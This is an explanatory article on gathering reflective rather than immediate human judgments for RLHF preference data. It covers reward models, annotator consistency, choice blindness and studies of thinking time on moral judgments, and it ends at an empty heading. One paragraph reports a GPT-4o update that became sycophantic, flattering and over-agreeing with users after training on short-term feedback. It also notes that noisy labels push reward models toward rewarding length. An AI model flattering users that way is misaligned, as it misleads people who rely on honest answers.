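# Collecting reflective rather than immediate judgments in human feedback data

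## What is a reflective judgment, and why would it matter in training data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's opinions of its answers. Annotators, whom a company pays or invites, read two or more answers to the same request and record which is better. Each record is a preference label, and so is a rating of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up. A second model learns from the labels to predict how much people will like an answer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the second model predicts people will like. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current work on alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people want, and reports that all the leading labs use it.

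Most preference labels record a first reaction. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that people usually give feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or experienced the consequences. Some would judge the answer differently later. Collecting reflective judgments means recording that later judgment, either instead of the first one or alongside it.

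### From a label to a model's behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked answers that models had written, between four and nine at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per request.

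Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on those comparisons. It takes a request and an answer and outputs one number, the reward, which is higher the more the annotators would probably like the answer. In the last step, the chatbot answered a further set of requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the chatbot could drift from the imitating model to raise its score. This step used no human labels, so any mistake the reward model had learned from the annotators also shaped the chatbot's training. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

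To get from comparisons to numbers, the reward model relies on a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, and language-model training took it over. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same request, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

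The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the probability that one beats the other. Training sets the rewards to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between rewards. Solving the formula for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A.

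Suppose a user asks whether to confront a colleague who took credit for their work. Answer A is warm and tells the user to speak up at tomorrow's meeting, while answer B is drier and suggests a private word first. At first sight, 60% of annotators prefer A, so the learned reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41, and training makes answers like A more common. If only 45% of the same annotators prefer A after thinking it over, the gap becomes ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, and training makes answers like B more common instead.

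The push can also be much stronger than the majorities suggest, so a 60–40 split among annotators need not produce a 60–40 split in the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model to maximize the reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its starting probability. Without an optional extra term, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1, a value picked for easy arithmetic, and the model starts by giving A and B equally often, it ends up giving A about 98% of the time under the immediate labels and about 12% under the reflective labels. These figures are only an illustration, because real training stops short of the optimum and real models choose among countless answers.

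More labels won't fix this if all of them are first reactions, because a larger sample only gives a more exact estimate of the 60%. Corrections for carelessness don't help much either. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which would make a true 60% show up in the data as 59%. Random answers only pull a share towards one half, but a systematic difference between first and later judgments can move it past one half.

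The reward model cannot distinguish a reflective judgment that took an hour from an immediate one that took ten seconds, because the training data usually records only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

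In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A follow-up post added that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. According to a passage of that post in Futurism's news report *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. The case is suggestive but not a clean test, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. A count of thumbs-up clicks also doesn't show whether the people who clicked would have stood by their ratings a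 week later.

It is hard to know how much labs depend on human labels today. They also use AI-generated preference data, and Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. Human labels are still a serious expense, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small.

### Immediate and reflective judgments

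An immediate judgment is the answer a person gives without added time, information or discussion. A reflective judgment is the answer a person gives after a stated procedure of thinking, learning or discussing.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction between fast judgments, which take roughly 30 seconds or less, and slow judgments, which may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and talking to other people. It classifies judgments by the time taken and the use of outside information rather than by the kind of thinking involved, so quick analytical reasoning still counts as fast. The paper gives the example of a student looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes are mostly fast judgments, and a lecture can collect many of them despite errors that an afternoon of checking sources would expose.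 If a lecture is inaudible, fast and slow judgments agree, so the slow judgment isn't needed.

Annotation for AI is not always at the fast end of this range. The contractors in the 2017 robot and game experiments compared video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer. The InstructGPT contractors passed a screening test, went through training, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. But they did not know what would come of the outputs they judged. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked them to mark outputs as potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Even a conscientious annotator can therefore give an immediate judgment in this sense.

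Measuring how far a procedure changes judgments requires two numbers that are easy to confuse. The switch rate is the share of people whose answer changes between two measurements. The net shift is the change in the group's average or majority share. In the invented case above, support for A fell from 60% to 45%, a net shift of 15 points. Either of the following patterns among 100 annotators would produce that shift.

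| | A both times | A, then B | B, then A | B both times | Switch rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who switches goes the same way | 45 | 15 | 0 | 40 | 15% | 15 points towards B |
| People switch in both directions | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 25% | 15 points towards B |

The same fall from 60% to 45% is compatible with a switch rate as high as 95%, if 55 people leave A and all 40 supporters of B move to it. A reward model trained on the second round of labels would learn the same gap of −0.20 in all of these cases, because the gap depends only on the final shares. For a developer who wants one model for everybody, the net shift is therefore what matters. The switch rate matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a given person's label is a good guide to what that person thinks, or who wants to train a model for that person.

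An experiment that gives one group extra time and compares it with a separate group can measure a net shift but not a switch rate, because nobody answers twice. An experiment that asks the same people twice will find some switching even if nothing happens in between, since annotators do not always give the same answer twice. Switching therefore counts as an effect of the procedure only to the extent that it exceeds the rate in a comparison group that answers twice without the procedure.

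A third thing to measure is endorsement. A person endorses an earlier answer when they reconsider it and confirm that they stand by it. To measure this, the researcher shows the person their earlier answer and asks about it, rather than asking the original question again. Someone might choose B when asked again but still say, when shown their earlier vote for A, that it was reasonable.

### Where the aim comes from

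Philosophers have long separated better judgments from worse ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tested moral principles against people's "considered judgments", which exclude judgments made hesitantly, in fear or anger, or with something to gain. Accounts of welfare based on informed preference apply a similar distinction to what is good for a person. The economist John Harsanyi, for instance, used the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Critics reply that someone who knew everything might be so unlike the original person that their wishes would be a poor guide to what is good for that person.

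Neither tradition quite fits the annotator's job. Rawls was concerned with justice and Harsanyi with a person's own good, while an annotator usually compares answers to a stranger's request. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labelers might misread what the user meant. More thought could reduce that error, but labelers would still have to infer what someone else meant.

In the 2010s some AI safety researchers turned the philosophers' hypothetical into a design target. Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which would estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and take the action with the highest estimate. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a 2017 workshop talk, Evans discussed the proposal and gave five days of thinking as an example of "at length". Evans also explained that signals that are easier to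 collect, such as quick human judgments or advertising revenue, are correlated with slow judgments, so a system that optimises for them may do well at first, but the two diverge as optimisation continues. Evans and colleagues later noted that if recognising the errors in one lecture takes five hours, collecting millions of such evaluations is impractical. They went on to test whether quick answers could help predict slow ones.

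Evans argued for aiming at slow judgments rather than the truth because the judgments we are ultimately interested in depend on preferences, which aren't objectively true or false. Lambert illustrates this in *The Nature of Preferences* with two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The question of which poem is better has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States.

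### Different procedures, different judgments

Without an answer key, what counts as a reflective judgment depends on what "after reflection" means, which can vary widely. In the case of the user with the credit-stealing colleague, an annotator might get an hour with the two answers instead of a minute, which adds only time. She might get more information by reading what is known about how such confrontations tend to go, or learn what happened to this particular user after following the advice. She might see her own label again the next day and decide whether she stands by it. She might discuss the case with five other annotators. Or she might read an AI-written critique that describes the flaws in each answer. Researchers have tried all six kinds of intervention, on AI answers or on other questions.

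There is no reason to expect all six procedures to lead her to the same judgment. The discussion might win her over to B, and news that the user spoke up and got an apology might send her back to A. Many preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, so they depend on how the question is asked. A reflective judgment is always the product of some procedure, and there is no single real one that exists independently of the procedures. Christiano had a similar worry about the approval-directed design. Thinking for a very long time might itself change what a person cares about, and a few hours under ordinary conditions seemed a safer standard.

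A defender of the informed-preference view could answer that good procedures would converge if people carried them far enough. That may be true on some questions, but nobody can collect a label from the end point of ideal reflection, and a company that buys labels has to decide how long its annotators get, what they read and whom they talk to. If 58% of them prefer A after an hour alone and 45% prefer it after a group discussion, the learned reward gaps are +0.32 and −0.20, and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine which of the two a model should train on.

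## How settled are the judgments annotators give now?

An annotator who picks answer A may have had no preference until someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this doubt about opinion surveys in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electrical power, the answers fitted a model in which some people never changed their minds and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Confusing questions could also make answers unstable, but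 people who had shown an unprompted interest in an issue answered questions about it much more consistently.

An unstable answer can also reflect a constructed preference, one formed while answering. Paul Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, traces this idea partly to experiments in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when asked to value each one. Someone consulting a stored preference would rank A and B the same way both times.

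A model can learn nothing from a non-attitude in its training data, but a constructed preference at least shows what the annotator cared about at that moment.

### Do annotators repeat their own labels?

Researchers usually judge label quality by how much different annotators agree. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue for also checking whether annotators agree with themselves over time.

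In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". These strength ratings, which developers usually discard, therefore helped predict which preferences would stay the same.

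A 68% repeat rate suggests that about one label in five differs from the annotator's own usual answer. Suppose each person has a usual answer for each pair and gives it with probability a, independently on each day. The two labels match if both are the usual answer or neither is, so the repeat rate is a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.68 when a = 0.8. This is a rough estimate from ten people, and some who didn't repeat their choice may have moved only to "about the same".

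Some labels are more stable than these. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when annotators rated the similarity of two answers, then rated the same pair in reverse order after a substantial delay. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports lower consistency on a harder task, identifying the techniques of social influence in a text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators scored 0.44 against their own earlier labels and about 0.32 against each other. Some of the changes annotators made to their earlier labels may have been improvements, since they were gaining practice.

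### Four kinds of response

In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. In each, one person scored the same answer to the same message very differently on different occasions.

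| Kind of response | Example | Scores out of 100 | Cases (of 44) | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the score | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: depends on what stands out at the time | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully |
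| Measurement artifact: the task failed | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, still forming | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- Temporal consistency: does the person give the same item a similar score later?
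- Framing consistency: does the score survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order consistency: does the choice stay the same when the two answers swap places?
- Cross-item consistency: do the person's answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

When annotators choose between two answers, each of the first three scores is the share of repeated items on which a person makes the same choice again, and guessing would give about 50%. When they use a 100-point scale, ratings within 15 points of each other count as the same. An annotator who understands the question differently, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting", can still pass all four tests.

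Inconsistent labels can still be useful. Someone who would choose A on three occasions out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. They also consider the simpler explanation that annotators weren't paying attention, and reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. But someone can pass a check without reading every item carefully, and a careless click on a greeting looks just like a non-attitude.

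Neither of their estimates of how common inconsistency is is a clean retest rate. In PRISM, they looked for similar messages whose answers the same person had scored, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). A robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, found them in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers, and scoring two different answers differently is not inconsistent.

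The 44 cases in the table are those in which the message, answer and model were all identical. They are convincing examples, but because every case was inconsistent to begin with, they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The researchers also sorted the cases by their own view of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes.

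The evidence on wording is cleaner and comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. Each person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and others might disagree.

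### Does filtering remove noise or people?

The paper claims that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and moves mean ratings about 13 points in 100 towards "harmful". If so, those annotators are making the data more permissive.

Both figures overstate the effect of filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five at a time and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure seems to be the sum, 28 of 150, which would be the number of requests on which the two halves disagree. The 13-point figure is also a difference between the two halves. Because the halves are about equal in size and everyone rated every request, dropping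 one moves the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points.

An 11% change in verdicts would still matter, but the dropped ratings may not have been noise. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice, so the inconsistency score is based on requests that share a theme, such as child harm or privacy. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. A score well below 1 counts as consistent.

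But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues deliberately covered the range from benign to plainly harmful. An annotator who gives 10 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a predator's will look less consistent, and have a lower average, than one who gives 95 to everything that mentions children and danger. Filtering on this score could remove the more discerning annotator.

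Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter doesn't seem to remove any one social group. It could still remove a point of view, such as a permissive view of harm, because people can share that view without sharing a demographic. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people gave lower harm ratings, but traits on their own explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings.

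A retest would help settle this. If the excluded annotators gave the same low ratings a week later, the filter would have removed people with a different standard, but if their ratings changed, it would have removed noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such retests into ordinary annotation by repeating 5–8% of each person's items. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 job. No one has yet tested whether filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

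### When someone swaps the answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, they saw the selected answer alone on a new page and were asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer as if it were the one they had chosen. People objected on 18 of these 200 occasions, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

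One participant chose an explanation that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate" information.

Most of the written justifications were less damning. Language models sorted them by source, with some manual checking:

- 21% drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case.
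- 34.5% drew on the answer the person had really chosen.
- 35.5% were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it".
- 9% were objections to the swap.

In more than a third of the trials, people defended the answer they had chosen while looking at the one they hadn't, so they evidently had reasons for their choice and remembered them. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards.

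Participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference. To notice it, they had to remember the wording of an unfamiliar text with nothing beside it for comparison. A person can have good reasons for choosing one of two such texts and soon forget which one they chose. Paid workers may also notice an error and decide that reporting it isn't their job. Wu replies that workers who notice a swap but don't report it still corrupt the data. In ordinary annotation, however, the software records the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards.

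The study has one author, 50 participants and one source of answers. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of undetected swaps is 86% to 94%, but it treats the 200 trials as independent, although each person contributed four. Wu did not repeat any comparison to see whether people would choose the same answer again. Nor did Wu openly show people their real choice and ask whether they endorsed it. The experiment gives good reason to distrust explanations that annotators write after choosing, but much weaker reason to distrust the choices.

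### Ratings and choices

Slovic's argument implies that asking about the same answers in two ways should give somewhat different labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of answers in two formats. Each person rated answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Agreement between annotators was similar in both formats. Two people reached the same verdict on 54% of pairs when the verdict was based on their individual ratings, and on 59% when they chose directly.

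But an individual's verdicts in the two formats matched on only 60% of pairs. On 28%, the person had a preference in one format and a tie in the other, and on 12% the preference reversed. Nobody did the same task twice, so some of this may be ordinary instability. The sets of pairs that caused strong disagreement in each format overlapped by only about a quarter, so a developer who discards contentious pairs would discard different ones depending on the format.

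The earlier *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found an even larger mismatch. Scores for two answers shown side by side were inconsistent with scores for the same answers shown separately in 58% of 500 comparisons. It suggests this happens because annotators attend to different qualities when they can see both answers.

Comparisons sometimes produce more agreement than ratings. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both scored and compared the same paintings, and they agreed more in their comparisons on all four measures. Comparisons avoid differences in how people use a five-point scale. But each expert's ranking also combined many comparisons, which may account for some of the higher agreement. Higher agreement also wouldn't reveal a bias that all five experts shared.

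### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors tend to cancel in a large sample of labels, but systematic errors don't, because they push most labels the same way. If n people rate something with a shared bias b, and their individual ratings vary around the biased average with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of their mean is b² + σ²/n, so adding annotators reduces only the second term.

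PluriHarms contains an example of each. On two differently worded questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. On the two reactor requests, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the requests are equivalent, the wording alone shifted the average by 15 points.

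Comparing random halves of a dataset doesn't expose a bias shared by all the annotators either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels in half and compared the preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.966 for unlabelled advertising and 0.975 for labelled advertising. Random error had largely averaged out, but a shared bias would show up in both halves.

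Reward models tolerate random labeling errors fairly well, up to a point. If a random share s of labels is swapped, a true majority p becomes ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½). With 20% of labels swapped, a 60% majority shrinks to 56%. Most labels still favor the same answer, but the reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

Wu tested this by training two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons and swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping an estimated 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average reward gap, and an estimated 33% halved the larger model's. The standard check is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. With 10% of labels swapped, this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model, so a developer relying on it would probably miss the damage. With half the labels swapped, picking the best of up to 64 answers with the reward model worked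 no better than picking at random, even though the model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers increased.

These thresholds can't be applied directly to real data. The swaps were added to errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10–15%, and commercial reward models are usually much larger than the ones tested.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the 30% of labels where the answers differed least according to the model nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% where they differed most left it largely intact. The three-day retest suggests that people are also least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas an annotator with no preference would reverse only about half.

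Random errors in labels can also cause a systematic error in the model. As Wu swapped more labels, the smaller reward model relied more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. A chatbot trained on such rewards would learn to write longer answers, although no annotator asked for them.

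Asking an annotator the same quick question twice can estimate the random part of the error, but it can't detect a first impression that is stable and different from her reflective judgment. An annotator who likes the warm advice to confront a colleague at tomorrow's meeting will probably like it the second time too, if she again has only a minute to read it. To find out whether she would change her mind on reflection, researchers have to change the conditions under which she answers, which costs more than buying another quick label.

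## Does more time to think change moral and social judgments?

Time is the simplest condition to change. A company could disable the "submit" button for a minute, and if first reactions are a poor guide to considered ones, the labels should change. Psychologists have run many versions of this experiment, mostly on questions with no established correct answer, such as whether to kill one person to save several, how much money to share with strangers, or whether somebody broke a rule. The participants weren't judging chatbot answers, but the experiments show what extra time does when little else changes.

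### How to make people think more or less

| Design | What the researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Make people answer within a few seconds | Whether hurried answers differ on average | Some people miss the deadline, and others may not take in the question |
| Enforced delay | Refuse any answer until a set time has passed | Whether delayed answers differ on average | People can wait without thinking |
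| Distracting second task | Have people memorize something, such as a pattern of dots, while they judge | Whether answers depend on having attention to spare | The task may be too easy to matter |
| Two-response method | Ask for an instant answer, then show the question again with no time limit | Which people change their answer, and in which direction | People may repeat their first answer to look consistent |

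Of these designs, usually only the two-response method measures the switch rate as well as the net shift. Many experiments also tell people to think carefully, so any effect may come from the instruction rather than the extra time.

No design guarantees an answer free of thought. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, points out that theories of intuition don't specify how many seconds pass before deliberation begins, so someone defending a theory can always reply that the deadline left time to deliberate. This is a serious problem for the theories, but it matters less to a company that only wants to know whether labels made in ten seconds differ from labels made in three minutes.

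### Killing one to save several

Much of this research tests a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In one dilemma, an overcrowded lifeboat will sink unless someone throws a passenger overboard. According to Greene, people feel an immediate aversion to manhandling the passenger, and they need slower, effortful reasoning to override it and count the lives saved. People given more time should therefore be more likely to approve of throwing the passenger overboard, which philosophers call the utilitarian answer.

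Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested how thinking time affects moral judgments in 67 psychology students. Everyone had up to 35 seconds to read each of ten dilemmas. One group then had at most 8 seconds to say whether the proposed action was right, and the other had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In a second experiment, 80 students set their own pace, but the researchers told half to answer quickly and intuitively and half to take as long as they liked. The table shows the average share of "no" answers.

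| Type of dilemma | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to take their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, as a means to the goal | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Direct harm, as a side-effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal, such as pressing a switch | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the differences in the top row were statistically significant, and that row is based on three dilemmas. Still, a net shift of about 20 points is large and appeared twice.

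It is less clear that thinking caused the difference. Another 34 people spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then answered by intuition, and they also said "no" 31% of the time. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought explains this. Another possibility is that hurried people guess more, which pulls their answers towards 50%. Both hurried groups were at about 50% on the dilemmas where answers shifted. But on the side-effect dilemmas, hurried answers were slightly further from 50%, which doesn't fit that explanation.

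Later evidence mostly points to a smaller effect. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies (14,003 participants) that used deadlines, delays, second tasks, fatigue or instructions to encourage or hinder deliberation. The average effect was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. The measure g is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a g of 0.06 is a shift of two or three percentage points.

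Even that estimate may be too high. Small studies with results against Greene's theory were suspiciously rare, probably because fewer of them got published. When Rehren corrected for the missing studies, the estimate fell to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. A different correction gave −0.11, which would mean that deliberation makes people slightly less utilitarian, but that method tends to overcorrect. Neither time limits nor delays had a statistically significant average effect when considered separately. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016), one of the larger experiments in the pool, compared time pressure with delay in 1,100 people. De Neys lists it among the null or negative findings.

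The theory has some support from the studies that included a check that the manipulation had worked, usually by confirming that the hurried group answered faster. Their average effect was 0.11, or about five points on an evenly split question. This was statistically significant but not corrected for unpublished studies.

More time could also change answers to particular questions even though the average effect is near zero. Rehren attributes 81% of the variation in results to differences between effects measured within the same study. More time might make people more likely to answer "yes" to one dilemma and "no" to another, and a reward model learns from particular comparisons, not from their average. But nobody has shown in advance which answers will change, and picking them out afterwards makes it easy to mistake chance for a pattern.

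### Most final answers are also first answers

In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys used the two-response method to test whether people reach utilitarian answers by overriding a non-utilitarian first reaction. Participants first answered under a tight deadline while holding a complex visual pattern in memory, then had as long as they wanted to reconsider. In the vast majority of cases, people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer first, according to De Neys's summary of the results in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020).

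In the commentary *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene calls the case against competing fast and slow processes compelling and concedes that his theory needs revision. He still maintains that these dilemmas set emotional and rational processes against each other, citing studies of people with brain damage. On this view, both processes exist, but more time to think doesn't favour the rational one.

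The share of final "yes" answers that were also "yes" at first is easy to confuse with the share of people who kept their answer, but the two are different measures. Suppose that out of 100 people, 50 say "yes" both times, 10 move from "no" to "yes", 5 move from "yes" to "no" and 35 say "no" both times. Then 50 of the 60 people who finally say "yes", or 83%, also said it at first. Among all 100 people, 15% switched, some of them perhaps through ordinary inconsistency, and the share saying "yes" rose 5 points, from 55% to 60%.

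Extra time seems to matter more where a question has a right answer. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which time limits and similar constraints cut accuracy on classic reasoning puzzles from 62% to 52%. Even there, the constraints reduced the share of correct answers by only about a sixth.

### Time with something to think about

Perhaps people need arguments to consider as well as time. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) asked participants to judge a case of consensual incest between adult siblings. Most people condemn such behaviour at once but struggle to say why. Participants also read either a strong or a weak argument that the behaviour was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had extra time to reflect.

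Later studies have not reproduced this result, which would have suggested that a delay could make annotators more responsive to good reasons but not to bad ones. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two replications with Czech students, 347 in one and 717 in the other, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. Both samples were considerably larger than the original. In the smaller one, neither the time nor the quality of the argument made a detectable difference. In the larger one, the strong argument had a very small advantage, and two minutes of reflection did not increase it. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two failed replications of another experiment in the 2012 paper, in which people became more utilitarian after solving trick puzzles that reward second thoughts.

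Telling people what to think about has had more consistent effects. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* compares people who thought about the reasons for their choice with people who relied on intuition. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms in all three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants according to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. Greene's theory predicted nearly the opposite, because it linked norms and duties to the fast reaction. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* reports that time pressure made people less likely to punish a partner for behaving selfishly in a game, while a pause for deliberation made them more likely to do so. In the experiment with the pause, which had 508 participants, the researchers also encouraged people to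 use it to deliberate, so the effect can't be attributed to time alone.

The same problem affects what is otherwise the most relevant result for annotators, who spend much of their day applying written guidelines. Flanagan and colleagues (2023) asked people whether someone had broken a rule in cases where its wording and purpose could conflict. For example, a restaurant puts up a sign saying "No dogs permitted" to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings in a well-trained guide dog violates only the rule's wording, while a customer who brings in a naughty monkey violates only its purpose. Some participants had to answer within 4 seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

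Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, restate the human figures before testing whether language models respond to the same instructions. When people had 4 seconds to answer, breaking a rule's wording raised the share who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points, and breaking its purpose raised it by 39. After the delay, the figures were 66 and 24. The difference between the two effects is the gap between the guide-dog cases, which break only the wording, and the monkey cases, which break only the purpose. People were therefore 9 points more likely to call the guide dog a violation than the monkey under the deadline, and just over 40 points more likely after the delay.

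That change is far bigger than the average for moral dilemmas, and it was towards following the sign literally, which many people would say is wrong in the case of a guide dog. But the delayed group also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph. The wording of a rule is easy to cite in a justification, so writing one may have moved people towards the text as much as the 11 extra seconds did. An AI company that gave annotators more time and also required written reasons would be making both changes at once.

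### People who miss the deadline

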